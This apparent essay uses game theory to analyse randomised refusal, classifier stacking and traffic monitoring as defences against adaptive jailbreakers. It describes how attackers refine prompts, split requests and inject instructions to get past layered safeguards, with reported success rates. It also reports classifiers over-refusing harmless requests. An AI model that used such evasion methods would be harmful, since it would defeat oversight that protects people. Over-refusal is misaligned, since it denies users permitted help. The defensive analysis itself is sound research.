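# Randomised refusal and monitoring against adaptive jailbreakers: what minimax theorems justify

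## The game between a jailbreaker and a defender

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something its developer has trained or set it to refuse, such as working malware or a recipe for a nerve agent. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) build defences against jailbreaks, and people who write jailbreaks study those defences and adapt their methods. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. One of its old results is that a defender facing an opponent who adapts can often do better by choosing at random than by making any fixed choice. For an AI company, this result seems to support refusing some requests at random or checking a random sample of traffic.

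### Safeguards and adaptive attackers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published ahead of the release of Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, lists three layers of protection against misuse: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection. Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A guard classifier is a separate model that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. A monitor flags activity for later action, such as human review or a ban, and need not block the answer. An attacker who is flagged may therefore lose the account, whereas a refusal only withholds one answer.

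Safeguards also affect honest users through over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Some of it is deliberate. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 also block a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests around the prohibited ones. Guards that read only the prompt are especially prone to over-refusal. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). About 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Some of the "malicious" labels marked attempts to hijack the model's instructions, not harmful topics.

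An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and shapes the attack to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two attackers in tests of AI agents that browse the web. The non-adaptive attacker shows every agent the same default pop-up. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and can refine the attack over up to ten rounds of trial and feedback. Against chatbots, this refinement is easy to automate. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) adopts a method in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply and revises the prompt.

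One of the safeguards tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) was a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. At the same threshold, the filter stopped all of the hundred prompts that ended in a garbled, machine-made suffix, but none of the hundred that a search procedure had put together from fluent sentences. A block rate measured against a fixed list of attacks is therefore little guide to what happens once attackers choose their attacks with the filter in mind.

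### Two filters, two attacks

Game theory describes such a contest by listing each side's choices and assigning a payoff to every combination. Here the payoff is the expected harm plus a penalty for refusing honest users. The attacker tries to raise this number and the defender tries to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Attackers presumably do not care how many honest users a company turns away, but including the penalty does not change how they rank attacks, because it depends only on the defender's choice.

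Suppose a defender has two filters, F1 and F2, and an attacker has two attacks, A1 and A2. If we ignore refusal costs for now and count each successful attack as 1, the payoff is the probability that the attack gets through.

| | Filter F1 | Filter F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as "always use F1". A best response is the choice that does best against a given strategy of the other side. The attacker's best response to F1 is A2, which succeeds with probability 0.7, and its best response to F2 is A1, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The best single filter is therefore F2, which limits the attacker's success probability to 0.6. If the defender knew which attack was coming, it would use F1 against A1 and F2 against A2, and the attacks would succeed with probability 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Each side therefore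 does worse when the other can predict its choice, and even with the best pure strategies, the attacker's success probability varies from 0.2 to 0.6 depending on which side is predictable.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws the actual choice. Suppose the defender uses F1 with probability p and F2 otherwise. Then the attacks succeed with these probabilities:

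- A1: 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.5p
- A2: 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Raising p hurts A1 and helps A2. At p = 0.4, each succeeds with probability 0.4, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Any other p lets the attacker do better. For example, A2 succeeds with probability 0.45 at p = 0.5, as does A1 at p = 0.3. The attacker can also guarantee 0.4 by playing A1 half the time, which yields 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4 against F1 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 against F2. Since the defender can hold the attacker to the same 0.4 that the attacker can guarantee, this is the value of the game. The minimax theorems give conditions under which these two numbers must be equal. Randomising cuts the attacker's success rate by a third compared with the best fixed filter, without improving either filter.

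The defender doesn't have to hide the design. The attacker may know that F1 comes up 40% of the time, but must not know which filter came up this time, because randomising doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees the result before choosing. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes this assumption in a model of network security, where the defender draws a complete monitoring plan before each interaction and the attacker sees the probabilities but not the draw. Other models give the attacker more information. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the attacker sees the defender's actual move at each stage of a conversation before replying to it.

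### Why not run both?

The two-filter game leaves out the option of running both filters on every request and blocking it if either one flags it. If the filters' errors are independent, A1 gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and A2 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The jailbreaker then succeeds with probability at most 0.14, compared with 0.4 against the lottery.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for doing without it. If an input gets past one filter with probability p₁ and past the other with probability p₂, it gets past both with probability

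p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. The figure of 0.14 needs ρ = 0. For A2 the correlation can rise to about 0.33, at which point everything that slips past F2 also slips past F1, and the pair concedes 0.2.

But 0.2 is still half the lottery's rate. Whatever the filters' individual rates, an input cannot get past both more often than it gets past the stricter one. If the defender picks one filter at random, the input gets through at an average of the two rates, which is never lower than the stricter filter's rate. This also holds for an attack designed to beat both filters, provided they read the same text and neither alters what the other sees. So if only harm counts, choosing between filters at random never beats running both.

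The size of the advantage depends on how much the filters' misses overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions of the kind an AI agent might propose. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed 1.1% in common, but they missed 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, very close to the rate expected from independent errors. Filters built on different principles seem to overlap less, but nobody was adapting to the filters in these tests, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks directly on a stack of six safeguards, they succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, more than the 47% implied by testing the six one at a time. The best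 of the six alone let through 65%.

The main argument against running every safeguard at once is the burden it creates, much of which falls on honest users. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, including a strong guard classifier, the stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. Tested separately, the seven had refused 60 between them. Some of them rewrite the prompt or its context, which set off refusals that no single safeguard had produced. The guard classifier alone had cut attack success to 3%, and the full stack lowered it only to 2%. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a secret, is slightly more favourable to stacking. The game's hardest level blocked whenever any of several defences was triggered, and how much this inconvenienced ordinary users depended on how the defences overlapped.

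Counting wrongful refusals as losses can reverse the ranking. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 5% of honest requests, independently, so that the pair blocks 9.75%, and suppose 100 honest requests arrive for every attack. Let a successful jailbreak be a loss of 1 and a wrongful refusal a loss of h. The defender's expected loss per attack is then 0.4 + 5h with the lottery and 0.14 + 9.75h with both filters. The lottery gives the lower loss once h exceeds about 0.055, but above h = 0.12 the defender would do better with no filter at all. Running F2 on every request and adding F1 on a random share of them starts to beat running both at about h = 0.013.

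Compute is a weaker reason not to run two filters than it used to be. Anthropic's first production-style guards, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and 0.38% to the refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a lightweight classifier read every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a classifier that used more compute. In one version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. The final system used a fortieth of the compute of a single full-size classifier reading everything, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This is not quite the rule "block if either flags", since the first stage cannot block anything by itself, but it shows that two filters can share the work without doubling the compute.

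Anyone who proposes choosing between defences at random should explain why the defences cannot all run. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as human reviewers having time to read only some conversations, or the defences excluding each other. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) deals with prompt injection, in which text planted in a user's input or a document overrides the developer's instructions. It proposes varying the layout of the prompt so that attackers cannot predict where the developer's instructions end and the untrusted text begins. These layouts exclude each other because a prompt can have only one at a time.

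### What the dice are for

Besides drawing one defence from several, as in the filter lottery or the shuffled prompt layouts, a defender can use chance by damaging the input at random and taking a vote. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards makes four copies of the prompt, swaps a tenth of the characters in each, runs the model on every copy and goes with the majority. The random swaps are meant to break the attack, in the hope that a jailbreak depends on its exact wording and an honest request does not. The vote is meant to make the final decision steadier. The randomness does not need to keep the attacker guessing. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the method lowered attack success from 74% to 65%.

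Sampling traffic for inspection is a different use of randomness because it need not change the model's answers. A company that can review only one conversation in fifty chooses which ones at random, so that attackers can't tell which conversations will escape review. The effect on attackers depends on what the company does to those it catches.

All of these are deliberate, but language models also behave randomly for a reason unrelated to attackers: they draw each word fragment from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely fragments. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models at four temperatures with five random seeds each. For 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the outcome (refusal, partial answer or full answer) was not always the same. Requests for copyrighted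 text were by far the least stable. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused when always choosing the likeliest next fragment, and sampled ten responses to each at a high temperature. For 14.5–38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and not a refusal.

This randomness is not a mixed strategy in the useful sense, because nobody chose the probabilities to equalise the attacker's options, and they vary from prompt to prompt for reasons the defender doesn't control. Howard and colleagues treat the randomness as a weakness. Their method first checks whether the model would refuse without it and, if so, returns that refusal. This raised the share of refusals that survive high temperature from 91.9% to 98.3%.

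The effect of deliberate randomness depends heavily on how often the defender draws. A fresh draw is made for every request. A fixed draw is made once, for an input, a session, an account or a whole deployment, and then kept. In the two-filter game with fresh draws, the attacker can't predict the next filter from the last one, but does get a new chance with every attempt. If the draw is fixed for each account, the attacker can probe until it knows which filter it faces and then use the best response to that filter. This succeeds with probability 0.7 on the 40% of accounts behind F1 and 0.6 on the rest, or 0.64 on average, which is worse for the defender than announcing F2 and holding the attacker to 0.6.

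The shuffled prompt layouts show the same thing on a larger scale. According to *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026), the original scheme draws a pair of separators for each request from a pool of 84, and an attacker who sees one pair can build an attack around it. If all the pairs are equally likely, that pair will recur in one of every 84 requests on average, rather than in every request as it would if the pair were fixed.

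In the two-filter game, randomising lowers the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4. This result assumes a single attempt, known probabilities and a defender who cannot run both filters. Attackers of a real AI service can try again after a refusal, learn from the replies and use attacks that nobody listed. Whether randomising still helps against them may depend on whether the system refuses at random or inspects at random.

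## What the minimax theorems prove, and where convexity matters

In the two-filter game, the defender could hold the attacker to a success probability of 0.4, and the attacker could guarantee the same 0.4. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two values are equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Later minimax theorems extended the result to choices on a continuous scale, such as the threshold at which a classifier blocks. When both sides may randomise, none of these theorems requires the payoff to be convex or concave. The shape of the payoff does affect whether the defender gains anything by randomising.

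### Finite games

Write Mᵢⱼ for the payoff when the attacker uses attack i and the defender uses filter j. If the attacker plays attack i with probability qᵢ and the defender plays filter j with probability pⱼ, the expected payoff is

E(q, p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ Mᵢⱼ pⱼ.

Moving second never hurts, because the second mover can respond to what the first has done. So the attacker gets no more by committing first than it gets when the defender commits first:

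max over q of min over p of E(q, p) ≤ min over p of max over q of E(q, p).

In the two-filter game with pure strategies, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal for any payoff table when players can use mixed strategies. According to *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, this means that a player who moves first and reveals a mixed strategy suffers no disadvantage. The second player does not need to randomise, because an average of payoffs is never better than the best of them.

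The theorem also covers games with many moves. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, explains how von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might meet. A long game then reduces to a single simultaneous choice between plans, and each player picks a plan at random, with probabilities the player chooses.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this device to whole conversations with a chatbot. The attacker splits a harmful request into fragments that each look innocent. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues assume finitely many possible prompts and responses and a fixed number of turns, so each side has finitely many plans. The game therefore has a value and a mixed equilibrium, meaning a pair of mixed strategies that are best responses to each other.

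That equilibrium can be useless in practice. The payoff in their game counts only harm, so refusing every request, which helps nobody, is an optimal strategy for the defender. Minimax theorems take the payoff as given, so the solution won't account for honest users unless the payoff does. La Malfa and colleagues therefore look for the most helpful defender among those that never let an attack through.

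The theorem concerns mixtures over complete plans, so the defender picks one plan at random before the conversation starts. A defender that remembers the whole conversation can get the same effect by randomising at each turn, with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. This may not be possible for a defender that sees only the current prompt, because it cannot keep its later choices consistent with its earlier ones.

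### Continuous choices

A threshold can take any value between 0 and 1, so the options can't all be listed in a finite table. Glicksberg proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) that a mixed equilibrium still exists if each side's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoff is continuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains every point that its members get arbitrarily close to, so the interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both endpoints. A payoff is continuous if small changes in the two sides' choices change it only slightly. According to Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe's *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026), Jean Ville had already proved the result in 1938 for zero-sum games on an interval.

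Glicksberg's proof works with best responses. A mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over a possibly infinite set. A blend of two mixed strategies is another mixed strategy, so the mixed strategies form a convex set, one that contains everything between any two of its members. They also form a compact set, provided that we judge how close two of them are by comparing the averages they give to continuous functions. Now take any attacker's strategy f and defender's strategy g, and collect all the best responses to each. These collections have three properties:

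- They are never empty, because a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum.
- They are convex. If two strategies both do as well as possible against g, so does any blend of them, because the expected payoff of the blend is the average of theirs.
- They survive limits. If a sequence of strategies converges, and a sequence of best responses to them converges too, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the strategies.

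Shizuo Kakutani showed in 1941 that in a finite-dimensional space, any rule with these properties has a fixed point, a point that belongs to the set the rule assigns to it. Mixed strategies over a continuum need infinitely many dimensions, so Glicksberg first had to extend Kakutani's theorem. He chose finitely many points so that every other point was near one of them, then applied Kakutani's theorem to weighted averages of the chosen points to get an approximate fixed point. As the approximation becomes finer, compactness ensures that the approximate fixed points accumulate around some point, and the third property ensures that this point is an exact fixed point. There, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In a zero-sum game, the two sides of the inequality above are therefore equal.

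The two-filter game shows what the second property does. If the defender uses F1 with probability below 0.4, the attacker's best response is A1, and above 0.4 it is A2. If attackers could not mix, their best response would jump from one attack to the other at 0.4, and no pair of choices would be stable. With mixing, every blend of A1 and A2 is a best response at exactly 0.4, so there is no jump. Against an even blend, the defender has no reason to move away from 0.4, so the pair is stable.

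All the convexity in the proof comes from averaging, because expected payoff is linear in each side's probabilities. The raw payoff therefore doesn't need to be convex or concave in either side's choice.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, replaced linearity and continuity with weaker conditions. The attacker chooses μ from one convex compact set and the defender chooses ν from another. For any fixed μ, the payoff must be quasi-convex in ν, meaning that the defender's choices that keep the payoff at or below any given level form a convex set. It must also be lower semicontinuous in ν, meaning that wherever it jumps, its value at the jump is no higher than the values it approaches nearby. For any fixed ν, the payoff must be quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in μ, which are the same conditions with the inequalities reversed. Max-min and min-max are then equal. A corollary drops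 compactness for one set, although the side choosing from that set may then be able to approach its best result but not reach it. In the introduction, Sion credits von Neumann only with the linear case, but Kjeldsen shows that von Neumann's 1928 proof already covered continuous functions that are quasi-concave in one variable and quasi-convex in the other.

Sion's theorem can be applied to either mixed or pure strategies. With mixed strategies, its convexity conditions hold automatically because expected payoff is linear. *Stopping games in continuous time* describes the difficulty that compactness and continuity must hold under the same notion of closeness between strategies. A looser notion makes it easier for the set of strategies to be compact but harder for the payoff to be continuous. If we apply the theorem to pure strategies instead, and the raw payoff meets its conditions, the defender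 has a single fixed choice that does as well as any mixture.

*DUEL* (2026) describes a method that trains two neural networks, a Challenger and a Solver, against each other, and it uses Glicksberg's theorem to show that their game has an equilibrium. The networks' parameters stay in a compact set and the payoff varies continuously with them, so an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies, which here are probability distributions over networks. But the proof then equates max-min and min-max over single settings of the parameters, which doesn't follow. That step would need a condition such as Sion's on the payoff as a function of the parameters, and there is no reason to expect neural networks to satisfy it.

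### When the average choice is just as good

Suppose a defender's loss L(t, y) depends on a setting t and an attack y, and suppose that for every attack it is convex in t. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For such functions, Jensen's inequality states that

L(average of t, y) ≤ average of L(t, y).

The left side is the loss from always using the average setting, and the right side is the loss from drawing the setting at random. The inequality holds for every attack, including the worst one, so the defender can replace any mixture by its average without increasing the worst-case loss.

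Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949) showed in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off* that the minimiser has an optimal pure strategy if the payoff is continuous and convex in the minimiser's choice, and the minimiser chooses from a compact convex region with n dimensions. The maximiser may still have to randomise, but over no more than n + 1 choices if the maximiser's set of choices is also compact and the payoff is continuous in them. If the payoff is strictly convex in the minimiser's choice, the minimiser has only one optimal strategy, which is pure, so randomising does strictly worse.

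For example, let the loss be (t − y)², where the defender sets t and the attacker chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The defender can limit the loss to 0.25 by setting t = 0.5. If the defender instead tosses a coin between t = 0 and t = 1, the attacker can raise the expected loss to 0.5 by choosing y = 0. The expected loss from any mixture of settings is the loss at the average setting plus the variance of the setting, so randomising only hurts the defender here. The attacker does need to randomise, because the defender could match any fixed y and lose nothing. By tossing a coin between y = 0 and y = 1, the attacker keeps the defender's expected loss at 0.25 or more.

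Jensen's inequality applies only if the options can be averaged and the loss is convex, meaning that the loss at the average is no worse than the average loss. Safeguards can fail either condition. There may be no filter halfway between F1 and F2. If there were one that let A1 and A2 through with probability 0.4 each, the defender could always use it instead of randomising between F1 and F2. Thresholds can be averaged, but if a system answers on one side of a line and refuses on the other, its payoff jumps at that line, and a jump in the interior of the range breaks convexity.

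Quasi-convexity is not enough for Jensen's argument. An example that Sion gives to show why semicontinuity matters also shows this. The attacker and defender each pick a number between 0 and 1. The defender loses 0 by picking exactly 0 when the attacker's number is below a half, or exactly 1 when it is a half or more, and loses 1 otherwise. This payoff is quasi-convex in the defender's choice. The attacker can make the defender lose 1 against any fixed choice, but tossing a fair coin between 0 and 1 cuts the defender's expected loss to 0.5. Replacing the coin toss with its average, 0.5, brings the loss back to 1 whatever the attacker picks.

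Non-convexity gives a defender a reason to randomise. It can make an equilibrium hard to find, but it does not prevent one from existing.

### A game of thresholds

The argument becomes concrete with a classifier that scores every request for severity from 0 to 1. The system answers only requests that score below a threshold t. The attacker chooses a severity y and causes harm y if the system answers. Suppose that honest requests are spread evenly over the scale, so that a threshold of t refuses a share 1 − t of them, and that refusing all of them would cost c. The payoff is

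- y + c(1 − t) if y < t,
- c(1 − t) if y ≥ t.

If c = 0.5, turning away every honest user is half as bad as the worst attack. An attacker who knows a fixed threshold t will ask for something just below it, so the defender loses about t + 0.5(1 − t), or 0.5 + 0.5t. This is lowest at t = 0, so the best fixed threshold blocks everything, for a loss of 0.5.

A predictable attacker also does badly. Against a known y, the defender can set t = y, which blocks the attack with a loss of 0.5(1 − y), or set t = 1 and accept the harm y. The attacker's best fixed severity is 1/3, where the defender loses 1/3 either way. When both sides can randomise, the value of the game must lie between 1/3 and 1/2.

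We look for an attacker's probability density g(y) over severities that leaves the defender indifferent between thresholds. Raising the threshold from t by a small amount dt lets through extra harm of t·g(t)·dt and reduces the loss from refusals by c·dt. These cancel if g(t) = c/t. For this density to integrate to 1 over severities from a to 1, we need c·ln(1/a) = 1, so a = exp(−1/c). Against any threshold t of at least a, the attacker then gets c(t − a) from harm and c(1 − t) from refusals, for a total of c(1 − a). A threshold below a is worse for the defender, because it refuses more honest users without stopping any more attacks.

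The defender has to make the attacker indifferent between severities. The expected harm from severity y is y times the probability that the threshold exceeds y, so this probability should be a/y for every y from a upwards. It falls only to a as y approaches 1, so the defender must choose exactly t = 1 with probability a (an "atom") and otherwise draw a threshold between a and 1 with density a/t². No attack then causes expected harm above a. The average threshold is a + a/c, so the expected loss from refusals is c(1 − a − a/c), and adding the harm a gives c(1 − a) again. Each side can secure this amount, so it is the value of the game.

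For c = 0.5, a is about 0.135 and the value is 0.432, compared with 0.5 for the best fixed threshold. The defender sets t = 1 about 13.5% of the time and sets t below 0.27 half the time.

The mixture's average threshold is 0.406. A defender who always used that threshold would refuse the same share of honest requests as the mixture does, for the same loss of 0.297. But the attacker would always ask for something just below 0.406, which would bring the harm to about 0.406 and the total loss to 0.703. The mixture's expected harm is only 0.135, because the attacker doesn't know which threshold will be drawn. Jensen's inequality doesn't justify replacing the mixture with its average here, because the loss is not convex in the threshold.

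For a single attempt, drawing a threshold at random is equivalent to refusing at random with a probability that depends on severity. The system always answers requests below 0.135 and answers a request of higher severity y with probability 0.135/y. A request of severity 0.2 gets an answer 68% of the time, and one of severity 0.9 gets an answer 15% of the time. Both do the same expected harm. This single-attempt calculation does not cover an attacker who can resubmit the second request until it is answered.

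How much the defender gains from randomising depends on c:

| Cost of refusing all honest requests, c | Best fixed threshold | Loss with it | Loss with the optimal mixture | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Refuse everything | 0.100 | 0.100 | under 0.01% |
| 0.25 | Refuse everything | 0.250 | 0.245 | 2% |
| 0.5 | Refuse everything | 0.500 | 0.432 | 14% |
| 1 | All equally bad | 1.000 | 0.632 | 37% |
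| 2 | Answer everything | 1.000 | 0.787 | 21% |
| 5 | Answer everything | 1.000 | 0.906 | 9% |

The gain from randomising is largest when the worst attack and refusing every honest user are about equally bad. If the worst attack is ten times as bad as refusing every honest user, the optimal mixture does barely better than refusing everything. This is discouraging for random refusal as a protection against catastrophic misuse, because the model's assumptions are already favourable to it: the attacker gets only one attempt, the score measures severity perfectly, and the defender knows how bad each outcome is.

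A company would probably not want to draw thresholds from a continuous distribution. Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, recommends mixtures of finitely many choices, partly because a machine can generate only discrete random draws in finite time. In the threshold game with c = 0.5, mixing two thresholds is no better than using one. The best mixture of three uses 1/9, 1/3 and 1 with probabilities 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9, and limits the loss to 0.481. The best mixture of ten lowers this to 0.446.

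### Games without a value

The payoff in the threshold game jumps where the severity y equals the threshold t, so Glicksberg's 1952 theorem does not cover it. His 1950 RAND paper, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*, does cover it. The paper proves a minimax theorem for compact metric spaces when the payoff is either upper or lower semicontinuous in the two choices jointly. The threshold game qualifies because the system refuses a request that scores exactly t, so the payoff takes the lower of the two neighbouring values all along the line y = t and is lower semicontinuous. If the system answered such requests, the payoff would take the higher value along that line and be upper semicontinuous, and the value of the game would still be c(1 − a).

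In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game that lacks this property. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) describe it in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*. The maximiser picks a number x and the minimiser picks a number y, both between 0 and 1. The minimiser wins, and the payoff is −1, if y is greater than x by less than 1/2. The maximiser wins, and the payoff is 1, if y is less than x or greater than x by more than 1/2. If y equals x or is greater by exactly 1/2, the game is a tie and the payoff is 0.

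The maximiser can secure 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The minimiser can hold the payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither can do better, so a gap remains between about 0.33 and 0.43 even though both may randomise freely.

The game has no value because of how ties are scored. A tie scores 0, between the −1 on one side of the line and the 1 on the other, so the payoff is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. Aspect and Ewerhart explain the gap as a contest to choose the number closest to 1/2 while staying below it. No such number exists, because there is always a closer one. If all ties scored −1, or all scored 1, the payoff would be semicontinuous and the game would have a value.

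The failure also depends on the number in the rules being exactly 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart replaced it with another number α. The game has a value of 1/3 for any α between 1/2 and 1, and a value of 1/2 for any α between 1/3 and 1/2.

Rounding all the choices to a finite grid also restores a value, because von Neumann's theorem then applies, but not always the same one. On grids that include 1/2, Aspect and Ewerhart got 2/5. On grids that omit it, they got 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 or 1/2, depending on how they adjusted the rules for near-ties, and the last of these lies outside the gap. So anyone who solves a coarse version of a game on a computer should check that the answer doesn't depend on the rounding.

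The threshold game passes that check. Suppose severities and thresholds must be multiples of 1/n, and c is at most 1. If the defender rounds the optimal random threshold down to a multiple of 1/n, the expected harm does not rise and the expected loss from refusals rises by at most c/n. If the attacker rounds the optimal random severity down, every attack that would have got through still does, and each does at most 1/n less harm. The value of the rounded game is therefore within 1/n of the original game's value. With scores to two decimal places, the difference is at most 0.01.

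A game can also lack a value because a set of choices is not compact. In Abraham Wald's 1945 example, which Aspect and Ewerhart recount, each player names a positive whole number, and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture one player announces, the other can name a number so large that it almost certainly wins, so randomising does not help the player who moves first. According to a theorem of Ron Holzman's that they cite, a game in which every outcome is a win or a loss has a value if no part of it has the structure of Wald's game. A jailbreak contest would have that structure if a longer prompt always beat a shorter one and prompts could grow without limit.

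Mertens reports an example by Harold Kuhn in which one player picks a point x between 0 and 1, and the other picks a continuous function φ with values between 0 and 1 and an average of 1/2. The first player receives φ(x). We can read φ(x) as the probability that attack x gets past a filter that must let half of everything through. An attacker who draws x uniformly from the whole interval secures an expected payoff of 1/2. But an attacker who draws from a finite list of attacks, however long, can secure nothing, because the defender can choose a filter that stops every attack on the list and still lets half of everything through. The game therefore has no value if both sides must use finite mixtures. The usual theorem fails because the set of possible filters is not compact.

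Defenders can usually escape these problems even if the set of attacks has no structure. J. E. L. Peck showed in 1958 that a minimax theorem holds if one side has finitely many choices, as Aspect and Ewerhart note. A company choosing among a dozen filters meets that condition. Mertens proves a version that also covers thresholds. Stated for the defender, it requires a compact set of defences and a payoff that is lower semicontinuous in the defender's choice. The set of attacks can be arbitrary, as long as the attacker mixes over finitely many of them at a time.

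Khan and colleagues go further and show that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, without any condition on the strategy sets or on continuity, if mixed strategies can be finitely additive. Roughly, this means that a player can put probability "just below 1/2" without putting it on any particular number. The Sion–Wolfe game therefore has an equilibrium in this wider sense. They justify such equilibria as limits of equilibria in finite games. But a computer has to draw a particular number as its threshold, so a defender could only use the equilibria of those finite games.

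For language models, von Neumann's 1928 theorem is enough to solve the problem of existence, because the possible prompts, classifier scores and thresholds are all finite in number. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length and reads them as sequences of tokens (word fragments) from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 per prompt, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Scores and thresholds are finite in number because computers store them to limited precision.

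Bohnenblust and colleagues show that if one side has m choices, the other has an optimal mixture of at most m of its own. An attacker facing a defender with two filters therefore never needs more than two attacks, but it is difficult to compute which two of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts to use.

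## The first test of the argument: randomised image classifiers

Researchers tested the argument for randomising on image classifiers several years before they had chatbots to defend. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong class. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual attack follows the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error responds to a small change in each value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the picture back into the permitted range after each one. It can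 reduce the accuracy of an undefended classifier from 88% to zero. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

### Attacking the average

Some early defences used randomness to make the gradient hard to follow. One resized every picture by a random amount and added a random border. Another switched off randomly chosen neurons each time the network ran. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke both. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so they attacked the average over all draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If t is the random change to the picture x and f is the score that the attacker wants to raise, then

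∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can sample some draws, average their gradients, take a step and repeat. Ten draws were enough against the defence that switched off neurons.

The original paper on the resizing defence reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues brought the accuracy down to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. They also reduced the neuron-dropping defence's accuracy to zero. An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 47% accuracy.

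Mixing helps when an attack that beats one option tends to fail against another, as A1 and A2 did in the two-filter game. Here a single altered picture beat nearly every draw, so the defender was in effect choosing at random between copies of the same filter.

### The game-theoretic case for mixing

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gave a better reason to randomise. In its game, the classifier sorts pictures into two classes, and the attacker can move each picture by up to a fixed distance. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus λ times a penalty for attacking, where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty can be the share of pictures altered or the average distance moved.

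If the attacker faces no penalty for altering pictures, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every picture towards the boundary between the classes and the defender can do nothing to counter it. With any penalty, however small, no pure equilibrium exists. The attacker then alters only the pictures close enough to the boundary to cross it. This removes the pictures from a strip beside the boundary, so the defender does better by redrawing the boundary, and a different attack then becomes best.

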